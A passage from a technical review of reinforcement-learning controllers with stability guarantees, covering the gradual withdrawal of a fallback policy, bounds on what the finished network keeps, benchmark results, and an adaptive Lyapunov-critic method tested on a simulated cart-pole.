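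The learned policy acts at least this often on average, since the critic test can only make it act more often. After each episode, the algorithm moves $p$ closer to 1 and solves for the $\lambda$ that makes $\chi$ grow linearly towards $T$. When both $p$ and $\lambda$ reach 1, the learned policy chooses every action.

Bolychev and colleagues recommend starting with $\chi$ at about a fifth of the episode. A much lower value would fill the training data almost entirely with the fallback policy's actions. For the underwater vehicle from the wrapper experiments, they start with $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.995$ and withdraw the fallback policy after 2.7 million steps. If every episode lasts the full 1,500 steps, the schedule is as follows.

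| Progress towards withdrawal | $p$ | $\lambda$ | Expected random acceptances per episode | Acceptance probability at the last step | Expected acceptances in an endless episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.995 | 160 | 0.04% | 160 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99929 | 830 | 31% | about 1,270 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99990 | 1,366 | 84% | about 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1,500 | 100% | no limit |

The usual counting argument shows that the combined policy inherits the fallback policy's goal-reaching property as long as $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic is bounded below. Yet Bolychev and colleagues write that this theorem "should not be read as any kind of guarantee". They offer it as an explanation of why the agent usually reaches its goal during training.

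The table shows why Bolychev and colleagues are right to be cautious. At 90 per cent of the way to withdrawal, the theorem still holds, but the learned policy would act about 9,900 times by random acceptance alone before the fallback policy took over for good, and the real episode ends after 1,500 steps. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making early episodes noticeably longer than the fallback policy's travel time plus $p/(1-\lambda)$, the quantity in the last column. By the middle of training, that quantity already leaves the vehicle fewer than 250 steps for the trip.

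The floor on the critic's values is a second reason for caution. Bolychev and colleagues describe how to build one into the network, but argue that in practice the values stop improving without one. That may be true of most trained critics, but the training algorithm doesn't ensure it.

They also prove a uniform version of the theorem. It includes a formula meant to give a time after which the system stays near the goal, but the formula cannot do so, because a late critic success can still let the learned policy drive the system away again.

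### What carries over to the finished network

The counting argument no longer applies once the fallback policy is removed, so Bolychev and colleagues compare the learned policy alone with the combination it came from, which can still call the fallback policy. They freeze both networks and run the two controllers from the same starting state for $T$ steps.

Suppose the combination settles within a distance $d^*$ of the goal before the episode ends, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be the expected value of the greatest distance between the two runs at any step. Then for every $\delta > 0$,

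$$P(\text{the learned policy settles within } d^* + \delta) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

If the two runs never separate by more than $\delta$, then whenever the combination is within $d^*$ of the goal, the learned policy is within $d^* + \delta$. By Markov's inequality, the runs separate by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $\Delta/\delta$.

The bound is useful only when the two runs are very close. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an average difference between the runs of $\Delta = 1$ centimetre, a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\delta = 25$ centimetres. With $\Delta = 10$ centimetres, it requires $\delta = 2.5$ metres.

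Unlike the convergence theorems, this theorem covers finite episodes, so a designer can estimate both $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ from simulated runs. But estimating $\Delta$ means running the learned policy alone many times, and the designer can already count how often it reaches the goal in those runs. If it settles within $d^*$ in all of 300 runs, then without widening the tolerance, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem is a weaker test than counting successes, though it helps to explain why a network might keep what it learned under supervision.

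Changing $\lambda$ in the frozen combination does not solve this problem. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the combination behaves almost identically to the learned policy and $\Delta$ can be small, but assuming that the combination succeeds is then nearly the same as assuming that the learned policy does. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the combination succeed more reliably, but the combination's path may differ more from the learned policy's.

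Randomness in the environment makes the bound even looser. Bolychev and colleagues define $\Delta$ for two independent runs, so it can be large even when the two policies are identical. The treasure-collecting robot is an extreme case, because its state includes the position of a randomly moving treasure and an indicator that changes from 1 to 0 when the robot catches it. If the two robots catch their treasures at different times, their states differ by at least 1 at some step. If this happens in nearly every pair of runs, $\Delta$ is about 1 or more, and the bound is useless unless $\delta$ is larger than $\Delta$. But the robot starts less than 1 metre from the centre of its goal, so with such a $\delta$ it would already count as having arrived at its starting point.

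Comparing only the robots' positions is enough for the proof, so a designer could ignore the treasure. Bolychev and colleagues also point out that the two runs may share the same random disturbances, in which case identical policies have a $\Delta$ of zero. This is possible in a simulator but not on a physical machine. They estimated $\Delta$ for the underwater vehicle, whose equations of motion contain no randomness.

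### Results after withdrawal

Bolychev and colleagues trained each agent on the underwater vehicle and the treasure-collecting robot for 3 million steps with ten random seeds. Plain TD3 and SAC had no access to the fallback policy, but residual reinforcement learning did. Its network learns a correction that the controller adds to the fallback policy's action at every step, so the finished controller still needs both the network and the fallback policy. The new method could also run on PPO, but they tested it only with TD3 and SAC and did not include PPO in the comparison.

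The table covers the last 300,000 steps, after the fallback policy had been removed. "Depth" is the farthest the vehicle went into the contaminated zone in each episode, averaged over episodes. The other columns are percentages of episodes.

| Controller | Vehicle: goal reached | Vehicle: depth | Robot: goal reached | Robot: treasure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy alone | 100 | 0.54 | 100 | 17 |
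| Withdrawal, TD3 | 99.2 | 0.010 | 94.1 | 99.8 |
| Residual, TD3 | 95.6 | 0.021 | 76.2 | 99.3 |
| Plain TD3 | 76.4 | 0.015 | 31.7 | 99.9 |
| Withdrawal, SAC | 99.5 | 0.005 | 85.1 | 99.6 |
| Residual, SAC | 99.1 | 0.012 | 66.6 | 98.9 |
| Plain SAC | 90.3 | 0.007 | 11.0 | 99.8 |

On the vehicle, the networks kept almost all of the fallback policy's reliability and learned to stay almost entirely out of the contaminated zone. Residual SAC reached the goal about as often. Plain SAC averaged 90 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 29 points across seeds, which is consistent with nine networks almost always succeeding and one almost always failing.

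The methods differ more clearly on the treasure task. Every learning agent caught the treasure in at least 98.9 per cent of episodes, but many then failed to reach the goal. Withdrawal did much better than the other learning methods, but its networks still missed the goal in 6 per cent of episodes with TD3 and 15 per cent with SAC, while the fallback policy never missed it. Malaniya and colleagues' wrapper, which keeps the fallback policy, reached the goal in every trial of the same task at its two most cautious settings. These percentages come from training episodes in which the networks could still change, so a frozen final network might do somewhat better or worse.

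While the fallback policy was still in place, the new method reached the goal more often than the other methods from the first episodes of training onward. Its success rate dipped slightly near the end, when the fallback policy acted too rarely to correct every mistake. Its total cost per episode was lower than theirs or about the same.

Bolychev and colleagues also trained agents without the critic test, so the learned policy acted only on the fading random schedule. Costs were generally higher and more variable, which suggests that the test is useful during learning. However, removing it also reduced the learned policy's share of the actions, especially on the treasure task. The agents may have learned less because the learned policy had less practice, regardless of when it acted. The random-timing control described earlier would separate the two explanations.

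### When to withdraw

The schedule depends only on the number of training steps, so the fallback policy is removed after 2.7 million steps whether or not the network can reach the goal without it. In tests on the underwater vehicle, removing it earlier made the network less likely to reach the goal. On the treasure task with SAC, relying more on the learned policy at the start, by raising the initial value of $p/(1-\lambda)$ from 22.5 to 160, also reduced the goal-reaching rate.

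Other methods tie the withdrawal to the learner's progress. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a guide policy controls the first part of each episode and the learner controls the rest. The guide's part becomes shorter once the pair performs well enough, so the learner practises the last steps to the goal first. Under Bolychev and colleagues' schedule, by contrast, the learned policy in early episodes acts mostly at the start, and the fallback policy then takes the system to the goal. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large pretrained robot model to guide a PPO agent, and switches the guidance off permanently once the agent's average results have clearly improved. Such a condition would prevent withdrawing the fallback policy too early, although good average results do not prove that the learner reaches the goal from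 every state.

### Decrease from the critic's own parameters

*On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya, 2022) was an earlier attempt to reduce the role of the fallback policy, but it did not eliminate that policy. In its method, the fallback policy acts whenever the critic's value does not fall fast enough, while the agent searches for better weights. Its stability theorem also assumes that the critic can represent every positive multiple of a Lyapunov function for the fallback policy.

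Osinenko's 2026 method does not use a second controller. It applies to systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $f$ and $g$ known. The critic $V(x, \theta)$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, each restricted to a bounded range. For every permitted $\theta$, the critic must lie between the same two increasing functions of the distance from the target. The critic is an adjustable Lyapunov candidate, from which the controller also computes its action. It does not estimate future cost and uses no cost data.

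While the system moves, the parameters move too, so the critic's value changes at the rate

$$\dot V = \underbrace{\nabla_x V^\top (f + gu)}_{\text{movement}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta V^\top \dot\theta}_{\text{refitting}}.$$

This is the continuous-time version of the earlier split between movement and refitting. The designer chooses a function $w(x)$ that is positive away from the target and requires $\dot V \le -w(x)$ at all times. If the state's motion doesn't decrease $V$ fast enough, the parameters can change to supply the rest of the decrease.

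In CALF, refitting can hide a detour. It can do so here too, but only for a while. Adding up the required decreases gives

$$\int_0^t w(x(s))\,ds \le V(x(0), \theta(0)),$$

so by the usual Lyapunov argument, a system that stays in a bounded region and satisfies the condition forever must converge. In CALF, the fallback policy finishes the job once a similar budget runs out. Here the same controller has to finish it, so the theorem assumes that suitable parameter movements always exist. This assumption is called persistent feasibility.

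### The projection and the feasibility test

Suppose the designer would like the parameters to move with velocity $v_0$, for instance back towards their starting values. The algorithm chooses the velocity $v$ closest to $v_0$ that satisfies both

$$\theta + \tau v \in \Theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x V^\top(f + gu) + w(x) + \nabla_\theta V^\top v \le 0,$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of permitted parameters. The time constant $\tau$ limits how fast they can move. The first condition keeps them in range and the second enforces the decrease.

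The algorithm has to impose both conditions together. Suppose two parameters are at the bottom of their ranges, so neither velocity may be negative, and the decrease condition is $v_1 + v_2 \le 1$. The velocity $(-1, 2)$ satisfies the decrease condition but would take the first parameter out of range. Setting the first component to zero gives $(0, 2)$, which violates the decrease condition.

Whether any suitable velocity exists at a given moment has an exact answer. With $q = \nabla_\theta V$, one exists if and only if

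$$\nabla_x V^\top(f + gu) + w(x) \le \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(q^\top\theta - \min_{y \in \Theta} q^\top y\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the fastest decrease in the critic that parameter movement can produce. If each parameter has its own range, the minimum is reached when each one moves toward the end of its range that lowers the critic. When every parameter that affects the critic is already at that end, the right-hand side is zero and the whole decrease must come from the movement of the state.

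The chosen velocity can jump even when $f$, $g$ and $V$ are smooth, so the theorem also assumes that the resulting equations have solutions. It does not show that the parameters converge.

### A critic that gets stuck

Passing the test now does not ensure passing it later. Osinenko shows this with the system $\dot x = x + u$, the critic $V = \theta x^2$ with $\theta$ between 0.1 and 1, and the controller $u = -\partial V/\partial x = -2\theta x$. The controlled system is $\dot x = (1 - 2\theta)x$, and

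$$\dot V = (2\theta - 4\theta^2)\,x^2 + x^2\,\dot\theta.$$

With $\theta$ fixed at $0.75$, $\dot x = -0.5x$ and $\dot V = -0.75x^2$. The state converges and the critic's value decreases, so the family contains a good critic.

At $\theta = 0.1$ the controller is too weak. The state grows at the rate $0.8x$, so the movement term raises the critic at the rate $0.16x^2$. The critic would decrease only if $\theta$ fell faster than 0.16 per unit of time, but $\theta$ is already at the bottom of its range. Raising $\theta$ to 0.75 would give a controller that works, but the decrease condition does not allow this change because it would multiply the critic's value at the current state by 7.5.

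The problem also occurs away from the edge. For any $\theta$ below 0.5, the movement term is positive, so $\theta$ has to fall to compensate, which further weakens the controller. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0.3 with $\tau = 0.1$. The movement term is $0.24x^2$ and changing $\theta$ can contribute a decrease of up to $2x^2$, so the test passes easily if $w$ is small. But even if $\theta$ falls only fast enough to keep the critic's value constant, it drops to 0.118 after 0.79 units of time and the test fails. By then the state is 59 per cent farther from the target than at the start. A positive $w$ would make the test fail sooner.

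A designer who knows all this can start at $\theta = 0.75$, with a preferred velocity that keeps the parameter there. The decrease condition alone would not prevent a drift into the bad region, because lowering $\theta$ always lowers the critic. This analysis takes a few lines for one parameter, but nobody has a general way to find safe starting values for a nonlinear machine with a hundred parameters. A CALF agent that got stuck like this would switch to its fallback policy.

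### Swinging up a pole on a cart

Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole, using a force of at most 12 newtons. The simulation has no friction, measurement noise or actuator delay, and the track has no ends. The critic has 101 adjustable parameters. One of them scales a quadratic term that Osinenko computed from the equations for the upright position, using a standard method of linear control. Near that position, the policy reduces to the corresponding linear controller. So although the method needs no fallback policy that works from every state, the critic already contains a controller that balances an almost upright pole.

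A fixed rule sets the parameters at the start of every run, and the preferred velocity pulls them back towards those values. Nothing that happens in one run improves the next, so this is adaptive control rather than learning by trial.

The controller predicts the state at the end of each 2-millisecond interval, during which the force stays constant, and requires the critic's value to be lower there as well. Osinenko chose the settings using 20 starting states, then kept those settings fixed and drew new starting states at random. Two thirds of the new states covered a wide range of positions, angles and speeds, and the rest had the pole hanging almost straight down. A run counted as settled if, for the last two of its 45 seconds, the cart stayed within 10 centimetres of its target and the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, both moving slowly.

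| Controller | Starts | Settled | Also passed every decrease check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force held for 2 ms | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Same law in continuous time | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Force held for 4 ms, stronger smoothing | 300 | 300 | 299 |
| The 4 ms law in continuous time | 200 | 199 | 199 |

The 400 continuous-time runs reuse starts from the random set of 600. None of those 600 starts led to a failure, so the failure rate for starts of this kind is below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

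The 4-millisecond version had also passed all 20 development runs. On new starts, one run with held forces violated the decrease condition twice, by up to 140, against a tolerance of one millionth. These violations were far too large to be rounding errors, but the pole still settled, so a controller can succeed even when its certificate is violated. One continuous-time run lost feasibility. This version also had a stronger penalty for abrupt changes in force, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the longer interval.

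The smoothing penalty itself cut the median variation in force by about 92 per cent on the wide range of starts and 98 per cent on the near-hanging ones, compared with a 2-millisecond controller without it. That controller also failed a decrease check in one of 300 runs.

### Comparison with predictive control

Osinenko compared the method with a predictive controller that uses the same equations to plan 3 seconds ahead. Both settled the pole from all 100 near-hanging starts in the first draw. The figures below are medians.

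| Measure | Continuous-time CALF | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Time to settle | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Farthest cart position | 5.96 m | 1.79 m |
| Computing time per simulated second | 0.23 s | 0.38 s |

Predictive control was better on every measure except computing time. Its lower cost is expected because it minimises a cost over the planned path, while the critic only enforces a decrease. On a real machine, the cart's travel could be the deciding factor, because few tracks would let it move 6 metres from its target.

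The reduction in computing time also isn't enough to show that the method can run on hardware. Its controller has to finish a calculation every 2 milliseconds, and it missed that deadline in about 0.7 per cent of calls, with a worst case of 4.9 milliseconds. The predictive controller missed its deadline of 100 milliseconds in about 0.1 per cent of calls, with a worst case of 431 milliseconds. The simulation ignored these delays for both controllers.

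### The region with a proof

Osinenko proves that suitable parameter movements always exist in a small neighbourhood of the upright position. The proof uses exact fractions and bounds every approximation error. The resulting region fits within a radius of $2^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, in units of metres, radians and seconds. If only the cart's position is off, it can be off by at most about 30 nanometres. The tolerance for counting a run as settled is about 3 million times as large as this radius.

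Osinenko describes the radius as extremely conservative, so the true region may be far larger. All 500 successful runs from the first draw entered the certified region in simulation and stayed there at every later recorded step. But the simulations use rounded arithmetic. When Osinenko recomputed some of the paths with a second numerical method, the states differed by up to $7 \times 10^{-9}$, almost a quarter of the radius. The proof applies to the ideal equations, and nobody has proved that a pole that starts out hanging ever enters the region.
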